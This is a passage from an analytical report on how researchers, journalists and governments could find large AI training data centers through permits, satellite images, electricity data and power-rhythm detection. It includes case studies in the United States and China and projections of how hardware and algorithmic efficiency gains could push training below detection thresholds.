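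The number of data centers an analyst would have to consider also rises quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten use Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates, which are the source of Egan and Heim's range of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW. The range above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000. Pilz and Heim gave no separate estimate for data centers above 1 MW, but the number must be between those for the other two thresholds.

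These are 70% confidence intervals, so the researchers themselves put a 30% chance on the true number being outside each range. They based their estimate for the largest data centers on what big technology companies had reported, and checked it against the industry's total power consumption. They expected to have missed a significant number of data centers, especially in China and among smaller ones that companies run for themselves. Companies have also built many more since 2023. The real number of candidates is therefore probably higher, which makes the search harder.

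### A satellite test with four small sites

The main evidence for the 10 MW threshold comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which judges whether buildings in satellite images are data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample. It missed four smaller ones of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the two smallest was a university's computing cluster.

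This result fits the argument about cooling equipment, but it rests on only four sites. A classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The classifier missed every site below 10 MW, but the largest of those had 3.2 MW, so the sample seems to have had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW. The classifier could therefore start to fail well below 10 MW.

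Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their line is based on a single study. They think Clymer's test is enough to show that data centers of about 10 MW are detectable, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. Smaller sites might be detectable with more work, and intelligence agencies may already have better methods.

They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. This could matter more than the four misses, because a classifier that flagged every large building would find every data center above 10 MW and still be useless for a search. Even a low rate of these mistakes can produce many false alarms when the search covers enough buildings.

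### Why most flagged sites can be the wrong ones

Suppose that an analyst has a way of screening candidates that flags 95% of private training sites and wrongly flags only 1% of other sites. Nobody has shown that a real search is this accurate. If the analyst applies it to 1,000 data centers, roughly the number above 10 MW, and 10 of them are private training sites, the expected results are:

- Correct flags: 10 × 95% = 9.5
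- False flags: 990 × 1% = 9.9
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.5 ÷ 19.4 = 49%

Now suppose that the same 10 training sites could be anywhere among 30,000 data centers, the upper estimate for those above 0.1 MW:

- Correct flags: 10 × 95% = 9.5
- False flags: 29,990 × 1% = 299.9
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.5 ÷ 309.4 = 3%

The screen is equally accurate in both cases, but about half of its flags are right in the first case and only about 3% in the second. For half of its flags to be right among 30,000 data centers, the screen could wrongly flag at most about one in 3,000 of those that aren't training sites.

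Even the list with 300 false flags would be useful, because the analyst would have about 310 sites to investigate instead of 30,000. But it would be dangerous to treat a flag as proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests that satellite and aerial images would be especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The images help decide where to send inspectors, who can then find out what is inside.

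A second screen would also help if it made different mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records because the two are independent. If the electricity records had the same error rates as the first screen, applying them to the 309 flagged sites would leave about 9 training sites and 3 others, so three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct.

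Images and electricity records are not fully independent sources, because some other facilities look like training sites in both. A Bitcoin mine has large cooling fans and uses electricity around the clock, so it could easily pass both screens. An analyst who has already used both sources would probably learn more from something else, such as the owner's business or the type of equipment it has ordered.

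The calculation for 30,000 sites also understates the number of false flags, because it counts only data centers. At 0.1 MW, an analyst relying on electricity use would have to consider ordinary businesses too. If there were a million of them, a 1% error rate would produce 10,000 false flags, and only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

### The rhythm of a training run

A fast electricity meter might be able to detect one difference between training and inference. In synchronised training, thousands of chips work on the same model in step. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all the chips exchange and combine their results before starting the next round. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, and because they do this together, the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second.

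Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter for the whole site could detect this rhythm. They simulated training with an existing model based on published measurements, in which calculation takes 55% to 80% of each round and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. If one training run used all the chips at the 200 MW example site, the site's power use could therefore swing by tens of megawatts. Power use during inference fluctuates irregularly, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

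The rhythm of a real training run is not perfectly steady either. Each round has to wait for the slowest chip, and an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency may therefore fail. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. It works as follows:

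1. Divide five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. In each frame, measure how strong every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second is, compared with the typical level in that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames with the highest score, choosing one frequency in each. The score is the total strength along the path, minus a penalty for every change in frequency, divided by the number of frames.
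4. Report training if the score is above a threshold that only 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run exceed.

This method detected at least 96% of the simulated training runs, even when their frequency drifted a lot. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings per second (2 Hz), and each reading can average the power over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Some meters filter out fast fluctuations before recording them, and these would need to take about 3.4 readings per second.

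A monthly electricity bill can't show this rhythm because it gives only the total for about 2.6 million seconds. Even a meter that reports every 15 minutes averages over about 900 rounds of training, and a permit contains no measurements of electricity use. The phasor measurement units that the Southwest Power Pool requires for large loads should be fast enough to record the rhythm. Grid operators may therefore already have suitable data for some sites, although anyone else would need legal access to it.

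A 1% false-alarm rate would also be too high for continuous monitoring if every suspicious recording raised an alarm. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a site with no large training run would cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tried a test that combines evidence from many recordings, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

All the electricity data behind these results came from simulations, which is their biggest weakness. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method at a real site with many chips. Published measurements give some support to their simulation of training, but they built the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real electricity data. In their simulations, one large job also used 90% of the computing power, which is simpler than a cloud data center with many customers.

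The method could raise more false alarms at real sites because it detects any regular cycle, not only those from training. Kimpson and colleagues mention that inference can also produce one, for example when a company runs a large batch of test questions through a model. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, they also measured a slower cycle caused by the chip's own power controls. In their simulations, most attempts to disguise training failed, and the most successful ones made training much more expensive.

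Researchers have had similar success with real chips, but only with access to the servers. In a 2026 study cited by Kimpson and colleagues, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a very fast probe around a chip's power cables and could distinguish training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy. In another 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own sensors and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption if a government were trying to deceive the monitors, but more feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code.

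All of these methods also need someone to choose a site and measure it, so they are better suited to checking a known data center, such as one whose owner says it only runs finished models, than to finding an unknown one.

### The owner may not be the user

Even perfect evidence that a site is used for training would not show who is doing the training. Pilz and Heim distinguish between the building with its power and cooling equipment, the computer hardware inside, and the computing that this hardware provides. One company can own and use all three, or they can be divided among several companies. This allows four basic arrangements at a site where an AI developer trains models.

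| Arrangement | Who owns the building? | Who owns the chips? | Private training site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data center | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| Developer's chips in a rented hall | Landlord | Developer | Yes |
| Cloud provider's own data center | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | No |
| Cloud provider's chips in a rented hall | Landlord | Cloud provider | No |

Permits and grid applications usually name the building's owner or power supplier. If the named party is a landlord, the tenant could be an AI developer with its own chips or a cloud provider that rents chips to a developer. The records would look the same in both cases, but only the cloud provider would have a customer to screen. An analyst could therefore find a large training site and correctly identify its owner without knowing whether cloud customer screening would cover it.

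The distinction is even harder to draw when a company uses some of its chips itself and rents out the rest, as Google does. Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the Omaha data center but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", meaning that it suspects, but doesn't know, that Google's own AI laboratory uses the chips.

Even the largest AI developers commonly rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent it from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangements for individual data centers are often secret, according to Epoch AI. Even when outsiders know one user of a site, they may not know how much of the site it uses.

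Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Tracing chip sales can show that a company has enough chips for a large training run, but not which building the chips are in or who rents them.

The user can also change with no change visible from outside. When a rental contract ends, another developer can take over the chips the next day without a new air permit or load request. An analyst who identified the user from a two-year-old announcement would need newer evidence, probably from one of the companies involved.

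## Which sites have such searches found, and which have they missed?

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's AI computing capacity it has located, which is the closest thing to a success rate for this kind of search. In November 2025 its database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI put at roughly 15% of the capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 45% of the capacity in use, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

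### Why the other 55% isn't all hidden

Epoch AI measures its coverage by comparing the capacity at the sites it has studied with an estimate of all the AI chips that companies have sold. Any chip in use elsewhere lowers the coverage figure, whether its owner has concealed it or Epoch AI hasn't studied the building yet.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. The database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, although many of them still run AI chips. It also concentrates on the largest sites, and most of its sites are in the United States. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites listed at the end of November 2026. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad for balance, but it started with American ones and its coverage of other countries still lags.

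Small sites could account for much of the rest. A hundred data centers with 50 MW of IT power each would total 5 GW, nearly a third of the 15.7 GW that Epoch AI counts across all 99 of its sites. Many of the missing machines are probably publicly known. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* links to a separate list of more than 500 clusters of AI chips and supercomputers, which relies mainly on company disclosures and press reports.

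Epoch AI is finding it harder to increase the share of capacity it covers. In mid-September it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity, and by early November its estimate of that share had risen by only one percentage point. Companies keep installing chips, so the researchers have to identify more capacity just to keep the share from falling.

Analysts who have found the same buildings can also disagree about what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally treats buildings as one data center only if they are less than 10 km apart, and it ranks Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 MW of IT power by late November, up from 946 MW in September. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis that puts Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places. Each cluster combines several campuses, and the one around Columbus has more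 than 1 GW, about half of it for AI. SemiAnalysis' grouping would be more useful if Google trained one model across all the campuses in a cluster.

### News first, permits later

Epoch AI usually learns about a site from company announcements, news, other databases or social media, and then consults permits. The New York Times, for example, alerted it to new Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI knew only that they were in Madison County, so it searched satellite images of the area and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center it had already studied in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, its researchers also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

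Epoch AI's coverage therefore gives little evidence of how well records work without a tip. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes the project as a hunt, but the owners of its two main examples, Prometheus and Colossus 2, had announced them. Business Insider's search of state permit files is better evidence that an outsider can start from the records alone, since it found 1,240 data centers of all kinds.

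Analysts can find a site early and still misjudge when it will be ready. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that five sites would probably reach 1 GW of total power during 2026. Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle site have done so. Epoch AI expected Abilene to get there in July, but the six buildings Oracle had delivered by September would have needed only about 865 MW. It expected Prometheus to pass 1 GW in May, but at the end of November the site had 676 MW of IT power, or less than 950 MW in total even at a high PUE of 1.4.

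### Four sites and their dates

The order of events matters more than the final count to a government that wants to know about a training site before it opens. The table compares four projects, two of them from the same company. The dates come from published accounts, and earlier records may exist.

| Site | Early official record | Announcement or report | First operation | What the records missed |
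|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis, Tennessee | July 2024: utility's map of substations | June 2024: local chamber of commerce | August 2024 | More than 30 gas turbines |
| Southaven power plant, Mississippi | January 2026: application for 41 turbines | By November 2025: Epoch AI's notes | By November 2025 | 27 turbines on trailers |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 2024: minor air permits | January 2025: Stargate announcement | By September 2025 | The user's name and most of the power |
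| DataOne, Vineland, New Jersey | About 2025: zoning case | September 2025: contract with Microsoft | October 2025: first generators | 62 gas generators |

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, started building Colossus 1 in the spring of 2024 and opened it that August. During that time the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, marked two substations on a satellite image of the site. An existing one could supply 8 MW, and a planned one would supply 150 MW. The leading data centers of the time had around 100,000 H100s, which need about 186 MW by the earlier calculation. An analyst who saw the image in July would have known that a very large customer was coming, but would have expected the site to open only after the second substation was ready.

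The company used gas turbines instead. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, released thermal images of more than 30 of them running without permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. County officials held that the turbines didn't need permits, although EPA policy required them. In July the county gave the company a permit for 15. An analyst who relied on air permits would have missed the site's main early source of power for almost a year.

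The same thing happened across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the company parked 27 turbines to power Colossus 2. Public records obtained by Floodlight show that it had used 18 of them since at least November 2025. In January 2026 the company applied for a permit to run 41 turbines at the site. On January 15 the EPA repeated that such turbines need a permit in advance, but nearly two weeks later Floodlight's thermal drone footage showed 15 unpermitted turbines running. Bruce Buckheit, a former EPA enforcement chief, said this violated the law. Mississippi's regulators said that turbines on trailers counted as mobile equipment under state law and were temporarily exempt.

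If Mississippi was right, the company needed no air permit for those turbines, and a search of the state's permits would have missed them even though everyone had followed the state's rules. Outsiders knew about the plant anyway. By November 2025, Epoch AI had seen satellite images in which the turbines looked connected. From these images and Elon Musk's posts, it estimated that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2. One neighbor told Floodlight that she didn't know the company was coming until black fences went up across the street.

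Abilene is the only one of the four sites where air permits alone would have given plenty of warning. The first permits came in 2024, and Epoch AI judged from a satellite image that the first two buildings were probably in full operation by September 26, 2025. But the records were under the name Longhorn Data Center, and the first permits greatly understated the site's power.

### Forty-five generators in Vineland

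The developer DataOne is building the data center in Vineland, New Jersey, where Nebius will provide computing power to Microsoft. Vineland is probably not a private training site, because Nebius rents out the computing power and a customer screening rule could cover the arrangement. It is still a good test of the records because it is in a densely populated state, neighbors were complaining about it, and regulators were already looking at its plans.

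DataOne broke ground in 2025 and applied for an air permit for more than 30 large gas engines. The state's environmental agency found several deficiencies in the application, and DataOne withdrew it in May 2026. The company now plans to use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and could supply 300 MW. In the meantime, it brought in 62 gas generators, each the size of a tractor-trailer. The first ones appear to have started in October 2025, based on maintenance logs described in Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*.

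The state agency confirmed to Floodlight that it had issued no permits for the 62 generators and had no applications under review. A data company's thermal drone footage appears to show 25 of them running in late June 2026, and Floodlight's footage showed at least 45 running in August. The agency says it noticed the generators during an inspection on July 29, about nine months after the first ones started. Buckheit believes DataOne broke federal law. The agency hadn't yet decided, and DataOne said it was committed to meeting all permitting requirements.

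Permit files would have revealed plans for a large data center with its own power plant, but not that the plant's temporary replacement was already running. The withdrawn application was a clue, since construction continued and the site would still need power. Noise was a more direct clue. One couple less than a mile away had been complaining about it since November 2025, and the county cited DataOne in March for exceeding nighttime noise limits, according to residents who later sued. A noise citation is also an official record, but few people looking for AI data centers would think to search for one.

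The thermal cameras show which generators are hot, and so roughly how many are running, but not how much electricity each one produces or what the chips are doing. Someone also has to know where to fly the drone. Floodlight rented its camera for each flight, which is affordable for checking a site that has already drawn attention but not for searching a whole state.

### Comparing announcements with satellite images

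Companies' announcements can also be wrong because they describe things that don't exist yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares official claims with images of two sites, Colossus 1 and a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates.

Khazna, the developer in Ajman, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center with 20 halls. Satellite images support this. A free one from the day before the announcement shows the site's outline and disturbed ground inside it. An image from May, five months before anyone had announced a data center there, shows two fenced construction yards at the same location. But without an announcement, an observer would have had no particular reason to connect the yards with AI.

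In April 2025 Khazna reported that the building's steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations. The visible steel was not nearly complete until around August, when some of the eastern end was still bare. The Federation says Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but thinks it more likely that the company was being optimistic or timing its news for effect. Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. Its April statement moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, a schedule closer to the 18 to 30 months that most data centers take.

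The Federation counted 35 turbines at Colossus 1 in aerial photographs from spring 2025. It says the company received permission for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, which conflicts with Floodlight's report that the county required no permit until 2025. In both accounts, the site had far more turbines than any permit allowed.

By October 2025 a satellite image showed only 12 turbines at Colossus 1, fewer than the 15 the new permit covered, and the Federation concluded that the company had changed its behavior. That conclusion seems too generous, because at about the same time the company was starting to use the unpermitted turbines in Southaven. Counting turbines at one site can show whether it complies with its permit, but can miss a power plant across a state line.

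The study was more successful at estimating grid power. Images of Memphis showed a third substation that looked about as big as the planned 150 MW one, so the Federation inferred that it had a similar capacity. The utility had said in May 2025 that the site was receiving 150 MW and would get another 150 MW from a new substation that autumn. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published 300 MW but would also fit a much larger or smaller site.

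Two case studies can't show how often announcements are wrong. The Federation chose sites that were already well known, and the study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study isn't an independent test of that project. The author, a trained image analyst, writes that such images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. One recent high-resolution image can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and a finished data center may be hard to tell from other large buildings. The best time to look is during construction, when the ground is changing quickly and the unfinished floor may show where the rows of racks will go.

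### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

In China, analysts rely more on satellite images and local government announcements. Epoch AI's most detailed Chinese case is Huawei's data center in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put it at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Huawei started clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The site has three zones, but Epoch AI treats only two as AI data centers because the third lacks the necessary cooling. The first AI building was operating by June 2025, another by May 2026 and another by August 2026. Epoch AI inferred when the buildings began operating from finished roofs, parked cars and the streaks of color that moving fans leave in images.

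A local government announced that another building had completed a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished, allowed three months to install the servers, and estimated that the building would open in late December. So Chinese building records can be used in the same way as American ones when officials publicize them.

The chip estimates are less certain. A sixth building will reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI reduces this figure by about a quarter because racks in the surrounding development zone are 76% full on average. If Huawei fills the building, it will add about 49,000 H100-equivalents instead of the projected 37,000.

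Horinger is small by American standards. Epoch AI calculated that it had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, whose latest expansion in Memphis has lowered that share to between 5% and 6%. But because Huawei's chips are less efficient, Horinger needs about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. A Chinese developer using these chips would therefore need a much larger power supply to match an American competitor, which would make its site easier to notice.

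Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a bigger Chinese campus, also in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents. The data center company VNET signed an agreement with the city in March 2024, and satellite images show the first land clearing that same month. The first building opened about 15 months later. VNET has said that the campus handles work related to training large language models. Epoch AI thinks that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips, but marks both claims as speculative.

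Reporters can learn about a project from insiders before any record identifies it. TechNode (2026) reported in September that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was building its own data center in Inner Mongolia and planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips there. The whole project is supposed to reach gigawatt scale. Cloud customer screening would miss a site like this because the developer runs it itself. However, unnamed sources said DeepSeek would use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train models on them, so it may never become a training site.

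### Chinese approvals that name the chips

American permits describe engines in great detail but rarely mention AI chips, while some Chinese documents do the opposite. In July 2025, Bloomberg published an investigation of planned data centers in China's western deserts, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024 alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, the developers told the authorities they planned to use Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which companies need a US licence to sell to China. The projects would need more than 14,000 servers containing about 115,000 chips.

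About 70% of the capacity, or 80,500 chips, was to go into one compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. If they were all H100s, they would need about 150 MW, by the same calculation as for the example site. The files also include much smaller projects. For example, the energy company Nyocor planned to install 5,000 chips in stages, starting with 2,000. The Decoder, citing *Bloomberg*, identifies the intended customer as Infinigence AI, which was to lease the first 250 servers. An analyst with the Nyocor file would know the owner, the chips and the customer, all of which are hard to learn from an American air permit.

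But these were all plans. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts to supply AI computing, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Bloomberg found no evidence that the developers had obtained the chips or could obtain them. Former American officials estimated that China had only about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips. Local governments were offering cheap electricity and subsidies, which gave developers a reason to promise impressive hardware.

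Bloomberg interviewed more than ten people, including US government investigators and people in the Chinese black market for chips. They hadn't known about the Xinjiang projects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. This is some reason to doubt that anyone was smuggling chips on this scale. It also suggests that official documents can describe dozens of data centers for months before the people most interested in them find out.

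*Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* (Baptista), a Reuters review from November 2026, lists more documents of this kind, including a government prospectus from Jilin, a search for commercial partners in Fujian and a construction contract in Gansu. The Gansu tender specifies about 3,072 H100 and H200 chips but doesn't show whether they have arrived. That many H100s would need about 6 MW, so the site could be too small for satellite images to work well. The review also includes Shenzhen University's purchase of three chips, which someone could find by reading tenders but never by searching for megawatt-scale power use.

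Loan documents can show that the hardware exists. In November 2026, a company offered an Nvidia GB300 rack at a Shanghai data center as collateral for a loan and gave its serial number in a regulatory filing. Reporters used a public warranty database to match the number to a rack built by the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Another company at the site had described a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips in its loan documents. These filings cover only the equipment that companies borrowed against, a tiny part of a project that local media say could hold 800,000 servers.

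The site's construction plans contained a second clue, because they gave the total processing power and the energy supply. Chinese chips would have great difficulty meeting both figures. The reporters could therefore use the two figures to narrow down the type of chip, which is the reverse of Epoch AI's method.

### What makes the record thin

Many American developers ask local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can stop officials from telling residents which company they are negotiating with. The agreements usually affect which names appear in public records, and when, more than whether the records exist, because a rezoning still needs a hearing and generators still need an air permit. Residents may attend a hearing about a large data center without learning who will use it. This is an inconvenience for an analyst who already has a list of candidate sites, but it can make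 a search that starts from a developer's name fail.

Uninformative company names cause a similar problem. Developers often set up a separate company for each project for ordinary reasons, such as borrowing against one building without risking the rest of the business. Business Insider traced many of these companies to their owners.

That kind of tracing can also fail. Bloomberg traced the ownership of one of the companies in Shanghai to a firm in Japan called NeXPower. The Japanese company register listed only one firm with that name, but staff at its registered address wouldn't confirm that it was NeXPower's office, and the director's registered address appeared to be a vacated home. The reporters had a detailed description of the servers but couldn't get any answers from the company behind them.

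Late or missing applications are a bigger problem for estimates of size. Counts from Memphis, Southaven and Vineland total more than 120 turbines and generators that were on site without permits at some point. Advocates and journalists looked at these places because neighbors had complained or the owner was famous, so the figures can't show how common the practice is. It could become more common because, by Cleanview's count, plans now exist for on-site gas plants at nearly 60 American data centers, and the backlog for turbines is years long. Buckheit told Floodlight that the industry seemed to value speed above almost everything else.

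In other places the owner files on time, but the local government doesn't put the documents online. Epoch AI says the lack of documents matters most before construction starts. Satellite images can provide some of the missing information once work begins, but until then an unpublished permit may be the only evidence of how large the site will be.

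## How efficient would hardware have to become for a training site to escape notice?

The searches described so far found sites that use tens or hundreds of megawatts. They would find fewer if developers could train the same models with much less electricity, and both chips and training methods improve every year. At current rates, a developer could repeat one of today's very large training runs on less than 10 MW within about one to ten years, depending mostly on how fast the methods improve. But the largest runs use more power every year, so the records are becoming more useful for finding those runs, even as they become less useful for finding sites that repeat today's.

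### The power behind one large run

The electricity a site needs for a training run follows from a short formula:

- Power = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per joule × duration in seconds)

A joule is one watt for one second. Only some of a chip's rated FLOP are useful, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. The joules have to count all the energy the site uses, including cooling.

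Take a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is about five times the typical figure for recent leading models given by Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Suppose the developer uses H100s for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic:

- Useful speed of one chip: 0.4 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 3.96 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second
- Useful FLOP per chip in 100 days: 3.96 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 million seconds = 3.42 × 10<sup>21</sup>
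- Chips: 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3.42 × 10<sup>21</sup> = about 146,000
- Site power per chip: 1.275 kW × 1.14 × 1.2 = 1.74 kW
- Whole site: 146,000 × 1.74 kW = about 255 MW

The fourth line uses the same factor of 1.14 as before and a PUE of 1.2. At the average PUE of 1.3, the site would need 276 MW. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips use about 40% of an AI data center's power. At that share, a 700-watt H100 would account for 1.75 kW of site power, almost the same as above.

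The whole site performs about 2.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> useful FLOP per joule. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the H100 alone can reach 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. An owner could therefore improve efficiency by a factor of at most about six by running the same chips better. Even if every H100 worked at full speed and nothing else in the building used power, the run would still take 41 MW.

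Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic help more. The B200s in Abilene are about 1.8 times as efficient as H100s at the same precision, and using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles the peak speed of either chip. With both changes, and still at 40% of peak speed, the run would need 29,000 B200s and about 71 MW. Chips may not reach 40% as easily when the peak is higher, so the real figures are probably somewhat larger.

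The owner could also use less power by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, but thinks there are economic reasons not to go beyond about nine months. A competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, could finish with a better model. A nine-month run on H100s would need 93 MW. A government secretly breaking an agreement that its rivals obey might have less reason to hurry, but the same run on 10 MW of H100s would take seven years.

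A real project would also need computing power for research. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer that had to run its own experiments at the same site would need more power or more time than the formula gives.

### How large a gain would be enough?

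The table shows how much more efficient training would have to become for the 255 MW site to fall below four levels.

| Site's load | Why this level matters | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | Below it, a site escapes the Texas rules for large loads | 3.4 times |
| 10 MW | Below it, satellite searches become unreliable | 26 times |
| 1 MW | The cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or hotel's | 255 times |
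| 0.1 MW | The site fits in a shipping container | 2,550 times |

The 71 MW version of the run is already below the first level. Its site would still be a conspicuous building with a substation, but the owner wouldn't have to file the disclosures Texas requires from larger customers.

The 10 MW line applies to owners who aren't trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out actively concealed sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. By the calculation above, 100,000 H100s need 174 MW, so hardware would have to become only 1.5 times as efficient for the example run to fit within that power. For a capable government, the choice of detection line could therefore matter more than several years of progress in chip design.

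### From gains to years

The gain can come from hardware that does more FLOP per joule or from methods that need fewer FLOP to produce an equally capable model. If the two improve independently, their yearly rates multiply, and the time to reach a given level is:

- Years = log(gain needed) ÷ log(combined yearly improvement)

If hardware became 1.6 times as efficient each year and nothing else changed, the 26-fold gain needed at 10 MW would take about 7 years. If better methods also cut the FLOP needed by a factor of three each year, the combined gain would be 4.8-fold a year, and it would take about 2 years.

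A 1.6-fold annual improvement in hardware efficiency is a little high. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, and that of a broader set of chips by 26%. In its data on the largest sites, the record for computing capacity at one site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year (doubling every seven months), while the record for power has grown by a factor of 2.3 (doubling every ten months). This implies that computing capacity per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, nearly the same rate as for the leading chips.

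Estimates of the gains from better methods, usually called algorithmic progress, vary much more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts them at about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development, is at the high end. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the model that needed the least computing to reach each level of capability.

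The next table keeps hardware efficiency growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and varies how fast the FLOP needed falls each year. It starts from the 255 MW run on H100s.

| Yearly cut in FLOP needed | Years to 75 MW | Years to 10 MW | Years to 1 MW | Years to 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 9.6 | 16.5 | 23.3 |
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 3 times | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
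| 10 times (Ho) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The hardware rate matters much less when methods are improving quickly. With no other progress, slowing hardware efficiency gains from 1.4 to 1.26 times a year lengthens the wait to reach 10 MW from under 10 years to 14. With Ho's rate of progress in methods, the same slowdown adds about a month. Some of the hardware gains have already happened since the H100 went on sale in 2022. A developer starting from the 71 MW version needs only a sevenfold gain to reach 10 MW, which takes about six years with hardware alone or nine months with Ho's rate.

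### How far to trust the faster rates

Ho himself calls the evidence shoddy. Across the studies he collected, the uncertainty ranges run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies rarely publish how much computing they used, and models quickly reach the top score on the tests that researchers use to compare them. Fitting a trend line to a few models can therefore produce absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one version of its own approach could suggest an improvement of about 244 million (5<sup>12</sup>) times a year.

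Even a tenfold gain in training efficiency each year looks strange over a longer period. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate training would have become a million times more efficient between them, although their designs aren't very different. He thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, and that some methods give their full benefit only in very large runs.

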